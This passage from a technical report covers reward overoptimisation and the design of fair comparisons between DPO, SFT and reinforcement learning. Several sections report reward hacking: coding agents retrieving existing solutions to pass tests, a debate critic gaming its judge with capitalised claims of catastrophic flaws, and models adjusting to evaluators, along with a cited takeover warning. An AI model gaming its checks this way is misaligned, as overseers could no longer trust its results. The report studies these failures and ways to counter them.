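Time limits probably increased the effect. Evaluators had three minutes per question, which is too short for most people to read passages averaging about 5,000 tokens, so they had to rely heavily on the model's argument. The programmers had ten minutes and could run the code, but their error rate still rose by 14 points.

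A common remedy for overoptimisation is to collect new labels on the trained generator's outputs. These results suggest that such labels may be much less informative than the original ones. If half the programs are right and people err equally often on right and wrong ones, a label carries about 0.10 bits of information at the original accuracy of 68.7%, but only about 0.005 bits at the later accuracy of 54.3%.

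### Coding agents and their tests

Automatic tests aren't limited by fatigue or time as human checkers are, but generators can exploit them too. *The Verification Horizon*, published by Alibaba's Qwen team in June 2026, describes agents trained by reinforcement learning to repair software, with a reward for passing a set of tests. In about 4% of attempts, the agent retrieved material containing the existing solution. Those attempts passed 72% of the time, compared with 60% for all attempts, so training rewarded the shortcut.

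The Qwen team added a monitor that checks each attempt's commands, file edits and network use, and lowers the reward for known shortcuts. Between rounds of training, another AI agent looks for new shortcuts to add to the list. The table gives averages over three benchmarks:

| Attempts that | Without the monitor | With the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Passed without a detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
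| Passed with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

A developer who looked only at the tests would have preferred the agent trained without the monitor. Late in training, that agent's pass rate stayed high, while it passed without shortcuts much less often. But the same monitor supplied the penalty and measured the result, so the 60.5% may include shortcuts it missed.

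Web pages need a different verifier, since a page can run without errors and still look wrong. When the reward came from a model that read the code and looked at screenshots, generators learned to write longer and longer code. A verifier that clicked through the page in a live browser led to better results and kept code length stable.

Verifiers also help when developers use them only lightly. For whole software projects, the Qwen team used a model to select SFT examples. Training on 9,139 selected examples led to a score of 23.5, compared with 21.6 for the same number of random examples. Training for longer on all 19,050 examples, with no selection by the model, reached 24.8, so using more examples helped slightly more than selecting them.

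### Strengthening the verifier during training

The Qwen team concludes that a verifier has to improve along with the generator. Fresh labels are one way to improve it. Gao and colleagues calculate that dividing reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $\beta d \ln k$ to the final gold score. This assumes that $\alpha$ and $\beta$ stay the same in every round, but they might not under a fixed labelling budget, because each round would have only a share of the new comparisons.

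Debate can strengthen the verifier without more human labels. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), by Brown-Cohen and Kenton, describes experiments at Google DeepMind in which a language model judges solutions to competition mathematics problems. A model called Alice proposes a solution, a second called Bob criticizes it, and the judge reads both before deciding whether Alice is right. Only Alice's first answer matters after training, so Bob serves only to make her reward more accurate.

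When the judge read only Alice's solution, its approval kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. With debate, her accuracy levelled off at a higher peak. Debate closed about 45% of the gap in peak accuracy between training with the judge alone and training with the true answers. If those two peaks were 60% and 80%, debate would reach about 69%.

Bob also learned to exploit the judge by writing in capitals and declaring that solutions contained catastrophic, irrefutable flaws. In early experiments with no limit on the length of his visible reply, Alice's accuracy collapsed. A debater's prompt in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) allows at most 150 words outside the hidden reasoning. Brown-Cohen and Kenton acknowledge that such a limit may also prevent Bob from explaining some real flaws.

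Researchers at Arcadia Alignment worry that on questions hard to verify, models will become compelling faster than they become accurate. They tested debate on 28 questions, using best-of-n selection instead of training, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the debater and weaker open models as judges. On programming problems, choosing the solution the judge rated highest lowered accuracy, and adding a critic prevented this. On visual puzzles, choosing by the judge alone raised accuracy by about 20 points.

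Selecting the most effective criticisms didn't measurably improve results further, so an ordinary critic provided most of the benefit. Letting the proposer reply to the critic helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs in Lean. The judges gave their verdicts without reasoning first, and the problems all had checkable answers, so the tests don't show whether the worry about harder questions is justified.

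Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, warned in November 2026 of a high risk of an AI takeover within three years. He is concerned that training rewards models for high scores instead of for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). He also said that models already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator wants (Gibbs, 2026, *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*). He expects better graders to help for the next few generations of models, but thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control, according to Patel's summary of his view (2026, *Paul Christiano*).

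### Direct training under the same pressure

Direct training with DPO has no separate reward model to exploit, but it can still overoptimise. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports this for DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC, in models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters.

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) explain in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that both routes treat a reward estimated from limited comparisons as if it were exact. Suppose output A has a slightly higher estimated reward than output B, but the estimate for A is much less certain. B may be the safer choice, yet both routes favour A. Since DPO's loss is a poor guide to the quality of outputs, stopping training when the loss on held-out comparisons is lowest may not prevent the decline.

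The Qwen team chose direct training for user feedback partly because it expected generators to exploit a reward model. A language model classified engineers' replies to a coding assistant as positive, neutral or negative. The team then trained on the labelled responses using a method related to DPO that doesn't need pairs. The resulting model solved 59.8% of problems on one repair benchmark, compared with 54.2% for SFT on the same conversations. The team didn't train a reward model on this feedback for comparison, so the result doesn't show that direct training was the better choice.

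As a remedy, Barla and colleagues divide the comparisons among several DPO models and base each output's probability on the lowest that any of them gives it. If three models give an output probabilities of 30%, 25% and 1%, the combined generator starts from 1%, apart from a correction term, and then rescales all the probabilities to add up to one. This improved on DPO in models with 7 to 34 billion parameters. It requires no extra labels, but each model learns from only part of the budget. With three models and 9,000 comparisons, each would get 3,000.

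## How to run an equal-budget comparison

A fair test of two-stage training has to separate the effects of the kind of label, the reward model, the source of the training samples and the amount of computation, which usually change together. One design that does this uses summaries of Reddit posts. A developer has $10,000, one pool of posts and one group of annotators, who charge $5 to write a summary and $1 to choose between two (illustrative prices).

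### Dividing the $10,000

Every route should start from the same model. Raghavendra and colleagues found that DPO achieves little when it starts from a plain pretrained model, so the developer first buys some demonstrations and fine-tunes the model on them. The pilot and the search for good training settings also need labels.

| Item | Cost | What it buys |
|---|---|---|
| Shared starting model | $1,000 | 200 demonstrations |
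| Pilot, to test the instructions and prices | $200 | 20 demonstrations and 100 comparisons |
| Tuning | $800 | 800 comparisons |
| Training | $8,000 | 1,600 demonstrations or 8,000 comparisons |

Tuning counts towards the budget, because leaving it out would favour reinforcement learning, which has the most settings to adjust. For each route, annotators judge four configurations, comparing 200 summaries from each configuration with the starting model's. A win rate from 200 judgements has a standard error of 3.5 points. Even if all four configurations were equally good, the highest measured win rate would be about 3.6 points too high on average, so the final test needs new posts and new judgements.

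The same annotators should write the demonstrations and judge the comparisons, on posts drawn at random from the pool. Otherwise a difference between the methods could come from better writers or easier posts. The comparisons cover 8,000 posts and the demonstrations only 1,600. Covering more posts is a benefit of cheap labels, and a second version with five comparisons on each of 1,600 posts would show how much it contributes.

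A developer would spend the $10,000 on one route. A researcher who tests five routes pays about $21,200 before the final evaluation, because four of them share the same comparisons. The researcher doesn't charge the evaluation to any route, since it only measures the models.

Since the results are recorded by number of labels, the researcher can recalculate them for other prices without retraining, as Banerjee and colleagues did for human comparisons. The price can also depend on a choice about label quality. Banerjee and colleagues spent about $16 generating their synthetic helpfulness data and $1,053 judging it, because the judging model voted 32 times on each pair. One vote per pair would have cost about $33.

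### Five routes and a control

| Route | Labels | Training |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1,600 demonstrations | Fine-tune the starting model on them |
| DPO | 8,000 comparisons | Fit the generator to them directly |
| Reinforcement learning | The same comparisons | Fit a reward model, then optimise the generator against it |
| Best-of-n | The same comparisons | Have the starting model write $n$ summaries and keep the one the reward model scores highest |
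| Online DPO | The same comparisons | Let the generator write new pairs throughout training, have the reward model label them, and apply DPO |
| Fixed-batch DPO (control) | The same comparisons | Have the starting model write all the pairs in advance, have the reward model label them, and apply DPO |

In the human comparisons, the starting model writes both summaries. This helps DPO, which tends to do better on outputs like the generator's own. People and the reward model also label the same kind of pair, so with 8,000 pairs each, DPO and the fixed-batch DPO control differ only in whether the labels come from people or the reward model.

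| Question | Routes to compare |
|---|---|
| Does the kind of label matter? | SFT and DPO |
| Does it help to pass the comparisons through a reward model? | DPO and fixed-batch DPO |
| Do on-policy samples help? | Fixed-batch DPO and online DPO |
| Does the reinforcement learning algorithm help? | Online DPO and reinforcement learning |
| Does extra computation at the time of use help? | Best-of-n with different values of $n$ |

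Comparing SFT with DPO unavoidably changes the training method too. The reward model can label far more than 8,000 pairs, so a second run of the control with 80,000 pairs would show whether having more labels makes up for their being only predictions.

Best-of-n with $n = 1$ is the starting model, so raising $n$ shows how much each extra summary helps. DPO's implicit reward can choose among the same summaries, which tests whether a separate reward model chooses better at equal computation. To check the effect of extra training computation separately, the researcher can train DPO for as many GPU-hours as reinforcement learning used, making further passes over the comparisons.

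The reward model should start from the same checkpoint as the generator and learn from the same posts. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained one generator with PPO against 17 reward models and got much worse results when the reward model came from a different base model or had learned from a different set of prompts. Using a highly ranked, downloaded reward model could therefore make two-stage training look worse than it is.

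The experiment also needs at least two model sizes, because the ranking of methods can change with size. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, trained Qwen 2.5 models on school mathematics. At 1.5 billion parameters, the model trained with SFT solved 54.4% of the test problems, compared with 49.1% for DPO and 38.7% for a DPO variant called SimPO. At 7 billion, the order reversed, with SFT at 76.4%, DPO at 83.9% and SimPO at 85.8%. Part of the reversal came from strict marking, which rejected right answers in the wrong format, so the researcher should also report a score that ignores format.

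### Choosing the gold evaluator

The gold evaluator is the independent standard for the final summaries. People who supplied no training labels are the safest choice, if they have time to read the whole post. Wen and colleagues found that reinforcement learning made wrong answers more convincing to hurried readers. A language model is cheaper, but it may score some routes higher for reasons unrelated to quality.

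A link between the judge and the training data can bias the comparison. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, fine-tuned small models on responses written by GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 or Llama 3.3, then had the same three models judge the results. For each pair of judges, they measured how far a judge's rating of its own "student", the model trained on its responses, exceeded the average of the two judges' ratings of that student. The excess was 23.6% for Mistral-7B students of GPT-4o and Gemini, roughly what would happen if each student won 62% of the time with its own teacher as judge and 38% with the other. The excess was close to zero for GPT-4o and Llama, so a researcher can't assume a standard correction.

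A judge can also favour its own model family without having supplied any data. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) had four families of open models judge answers from all four. Models gave their own family's answers 3.4 to 8.4 points more support than the other judges gave the same answers. Comparing judges on the same answers avoids mistaking better answers for bias. The Qwen judge supported Qwen's answers 16 points more than other families' answers, but much of that gap existed because Qwen's answers were better. Its bias was 7.6 points when compared with other judges of the same answers.

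A bias of that size could create or hide a five-point lead. In the summary experiment, DPO and reinforcement learning start from the model's own style, while SFT moves the model towards the annotators' style. A judge from the starting model's family might therefore favour the routes that use comparisons. It is better to use judges from several other families. If they disagree about a route, the researcher has found a bias worth investigating.

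The order of the two answers also affects the verdict. Awuni and colleagues found that 55.4% of verdicts reversed when they swapped the answers. Choosing at random would reverse only 50%, so the models must have been responding to position. Showing each pair in both orders and averaging the verdicts cancels this preference, but loses some information because every reversed pair becomes a tie.

Human judgements on a sample of the final pairs can correct the remaining bias. Suppose the model judge agrees with people on a share $a$ of the pairs where they prefer the reinforcement learning summary, and on a share $b$ of those where they prefer the DPO summary. If the judge reports a win rate of $w$ for reinforcement learning, the corrected win rate is

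$$p = \frac{w + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

With $w = 55\%$, $a = 80\%$ and $b = 70\%$, the corrected win rate is 50%, so the whole lead was bias. Dividing by 0.5 also doubles the sampling error, so it takes four times as many verdicts from the model judge to match the precision of a perfect one. The human sample also adds error. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a bias-corrected estimate with confidence intervals, and a way to divide the human labels between types of response to narrow those intervals.

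### Measures besides quality

Verifier accuracy helps explain a result but can't replace testing the final generator. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models and found a correlation of 0.87 between benchmark accuracy and the quality of best-of-16 outputs. With PPO, accuracy predicted generator quality much less well. Reward models that matched the generator led to similarly good generators whether they scored 49.8 or 68.5 on the benchmark, or anywhere in between. These generators were about as good as one trained with DPO on the same preference data.

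Other experiments found larger failures. *R-Align* (2026) reports that, of two reward models with comparable benchmark results, one kept improving an 8-billion-parameter generator, while the other made the same generator much worse even as the reward rose. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025), the most accurate reward model was not always the most effective, even when accuracy was measured on the generator's own outputs. The spread of scores across those outputs also matters, because a generator learns little from scores that are nearly equal.

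The researcher should measure the reward model's accuracy twice, once on held-out comparisons of the starting model's summaries and once on new comparisons of the trained generator's summaries. With 500 comparisons in each set, the standard errors are about two percentage points. Much lower accuracy on the second set would suggest that training has led the generator to produce summaries that the reward model can't score accurately.

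One route may do better only because it moved the model further from its starting point. Researchers can check for this by saving several checkpoints from each run, measuring each checkpoint's KL divergence from the starting model, and comparing the routes at equal divergence, as Tang and colleagues did. They can also use the checkpoints to see whether quality began to fall before the end of a run.

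The comparison should also record output length. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a generator trained with a 7-billion-parameter reward model got higher scores from it by writing longer outputs, while length stayed much more stable with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. If reinforcement learning wins with longer summaries, a second test with a word limit would show whether it still wins.

Training on one task may harm performance on others slightly or severely. Li trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on mathematics by several methods, and their average scores on three general benchmarks differed by only 0.47 points. But Ivison and colleagues saw safety scores drop by more than ten points after training on chat comparisons. Running a few standard benchmarks, including one for safety, on every final model takes little computation. The last thing to measure is the computation each method uses,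 in GPU-hours for training and tokens per finished summary.

### How many judgements and training runs

Suppose reinforcement learning really beats DPO 55% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting this with the usual 5% significance test, the researcher needs

$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.96 \times 0.5 + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.5}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

independent judgements. A 52% win rate would take about 4,900. Lee (2026), in *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, aims for a 90% chance of detection, which takes about 1,050 judgements for a 55% win rate.

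It is safer to plan the full test around the smallest lead that would matter than around a lead estimated from a pilot. Lee suggests a pilot of 30 to 100 judgements for this estimate, but with 50, the standard error is seven points, so a pilot win rate of 56% is compatible with a large lead or none. The 780 judgements exclude ties. If evaluators call a fifth of the pairs equal, the test needs 975.

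Judgements of the same post aren't independent, so judging 780 posts once is better than judging 260 posts three times. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, describes the same problem in a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Allowing for the shared passages tripled the standard error, which is equivalent to having a ninth as many questions. When routes receive separate scores, as in mathematics, Miller recommends testing them on the same questions and analysing the difference on each one. If the scores have equal variances and a correlation of 0.5, this halves the number of questions needed.

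Testing many pairs of routes raises the chance of a false discovery. For five planned comparisons, a simple correction is to require significance at 1% instead of 5%. Each comparison then needs about 1,170 judgements instead of 780. The correction can also cause real effects to be missed. Li tested 19 alternatives to DPO, and one that scored four points higher failed the corrected test.

None of these numbers accounts for variation between training runs. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, Kirouane and Petrocheilos (2026) trained a model three times to reason in Greek, changing only the random seed, which sets some initial parameters and the order of the data. The three runs scored 76.2%, 68.7% and 76.4%. The 7.7-point gap between the best and worst runs was larger than any effect of data or training method they had measured. They calculated that detecting a 6.3-point effect would take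 about 11 runs per method, and a 3.2-point effect about 40.

Other training setups may be more stable, but a few runs give a poor estimate of how stable. In Li's main comparison, three DPO runs with a 1.5-billion-parameter model had a standard deviation of 0.61 points, while five runs at that size in another part of the study had one of 2.27. Li also found that earlier runs with supposedly different seeds had been identical, because the software did not pass the seed to the component that shuffles the data. A lack of variation between runs may indicate a similar bug.

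If $s$ is the standard deviation of the win rate between repeated pairs of runs, $k$ the number of pairs and $N$ the total number of judgements, the standard error in percentage points is

$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{k} + \frac{2500}{N}}$$

With $s = 3$, one run per route and 780 judgements, the standard error is 3.5 points, so a five-point lead would often go undetected. More judgements alone can't bring the standard error below three points. If $s$ were known, five runs per route with 1,800 judgements in total, or ten with 1,100, would restore the 80% chance of detecting that lead. In practice it takes somewhat more, because $s$ is an estimate.

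Each repeat should retrain the reward model as well as the generator. In *Helping or Herding?* (2023), reward models built on separately pretrained networks chose different summaries from the same 16 more than half the time. Most researchers can't repeat pretraining, but they can refit the reward model with a new seed and a new random sample of the comparisons. Using the same seeds for each route and calculating the difference within each seed also helps. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) did this for SFT and DPO with five seeds, and the variation in DPO's gain between seeds was far smaller than the average gain.

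### Turning a lead into a number of labels

A lead of five points may be worth a few labels or a great many, depending on how fast quality rises as labels are added. The label-equivalence ratio is the factor by which one route needs more labels than another to reach the same quality. If quality rises by $b$ points for every tenfold increase in labels, a lead of $\Delta$ points corresponds to a ratio of

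$$10^{\Delta/b}$$

With $b = 10$ and $\Delta = 5$, the ratio is $10^{0.5}$, or about 3.2, so reinforcement learning with 2,500 comparisons would match DPO with 8,000.

Finding $b$ requires comparing the routes at several budgets. The researcher can train each route with $1,000, $2,000, $4,000 and $8,000 worth of labels, with each smaller set contained in the next. Wang and colleagues found that performance was erratic below 5,000 labels and sometimes fell when they added more. Most of these budgets buy fewer than 5,000 labels, so the small budgets need more repeated runs than the largest.

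The ratio is sensitive to errors in both quantities. If the lead could be anywhere from three to seven points, the ratio could be anywhere from 2 to 5. If quality rises by only five points per tenfold increase in labels, a five-point lead is worth ten times the labels. If DPO's curve has levelled off below the other, no number of labels would close the gap, so the ratio has no finite value. The ratio is more reliable at a quality that both routes reached, because beyond the largest budget it depends on extending the curve.

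The ratio between demonstrations and comparisons has to account for their prices. Suppose SFT with 400 demonstrations at $5 each matches DPO with 4,000 comparisons at $1 each. DPO needs ten times as many labels but costs only twice as much, $4,000 against $2,000.

Compute costs can be included in the same way. If reinforcement learning costs $2,000 more in GPU time than DPO, DPO could have 10,000 comparisons instead of 8,000 for the same total spending. With $b = 10$, the extra comparisons add about one point, which reduces the five-point lead to four and the ratio from 3.2 to 2.5.

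### Changing the gap between judging and producing

If two-stage training does better because judging is easier than producing, its advantage should change with how much easier judging is. Swamy and colleagues tested this with two-word summaries and a ROUGE-L reward, but both also changed other parts of the experiment. The Hamiltonian cycle problem allows a cleaner test.

The researcher varies the number of roads but keeps every map at 20 cities, so that outputs have the same length and a check always takes 20 look-ups. On a map with nearly every possible road, most round trips are valid and producing one is easy. With fewer roads, valid round trips become rare. A program labels the pairs and can reverse some of its choices to imitate human error. If the simple-verifier explanation is right, reinforcement learning's lead over DPO should grow as the number of roads falls.

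The maps must be easy enough that the starting model sometimes finds a valid tour. If it finds one 5% of the time, 25 attempts have a 72% chance of including at least one. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, that chance is 2.5%, and even a perfect reward model would have almost nothing to reward during training.

A second set of experiments can make judging harder instead. The labels might also reject tours that break an unwritten rule, such as one against roads between two cities with the same initial. Adding more such rules gives both models more to learn, but knowing what counts as valid becomes a larger share of the difficulty, so the lead should shrink. The prompt contains everything the reward model needs to apply the rules, which isn't the case when labels depend on a hidden reference summary. The researcher still has to check that the reward model learns the rules accurately,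 because a poor reward model would also remove the lead.

With human annotators, longer source texts narrow the gap in effort between checking and producing. This changes claim (b), about people's time, but may not affect (c) and (d). The pilot should therefore record minutes per label separately from what the models learn.

### Results that would bear on (c) and (d)

For claim (d), that two-stage training yields a better generator from the same labels, the control helps to identify the cause of any lead.

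| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Fixed-batch DPO, online DPO and reinforcement learning all beat DPO | (d) holds, and the reward model helps even without on-policy samples |
| Online DPO and reinforcement learning beat DPO, but fixed-batch DPO does not | (d) holds, but the benefit depends on on-policy samples |
| Only reinforcement learning beats DPO | (d) holds, but the algorithm may be responsible |
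| No route using the reward model beats DPO | (d) fails for this task and budget |

The last row requires evidence that any lead is small. Lee emphasises that a test may find no significant difference because it had too few judgements. To rule out a two-point lead when the routes are equal, the standard error has to be about one point, which takes 2,500 judgements even if results don't vary between training runs. If DPO wins outright, the reward model's accuracy on the final summaries would help show whether the generator had exploited it.

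Claim (c), that learning to judge takes fewer labels than learning to produce, needs a separate experiment, because accuracy at choosing summaries can't be compared directly with the quality of written ones. Questions with a single right answer make a comparison possible. Under the earlier benchmark, which assumes a model either knows an answer or guesses, answering 60% of the questions correctly corresponds to judging answers with 80% balanced accuracy. The researcher can train one copy of a model to answer and another to judge, then count the labels each needs to reach its level.

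If the judge needs 1,000 labels and the answerer 4,000, the result supports (c) with a ratio of 4. If the judge needs at least as many labels as the answerer, the result counts against (c). Both copies should start with little experience of the task, since earlier training on marked solutions would give the judge labels that the comparison doesn't count.

If the judge learns from a quarter of the labels but reinforcement learning only ties with DPO, (c) holds and (d) does not. The researcher should then look in the second stage of training for the reason the advantage was lost.
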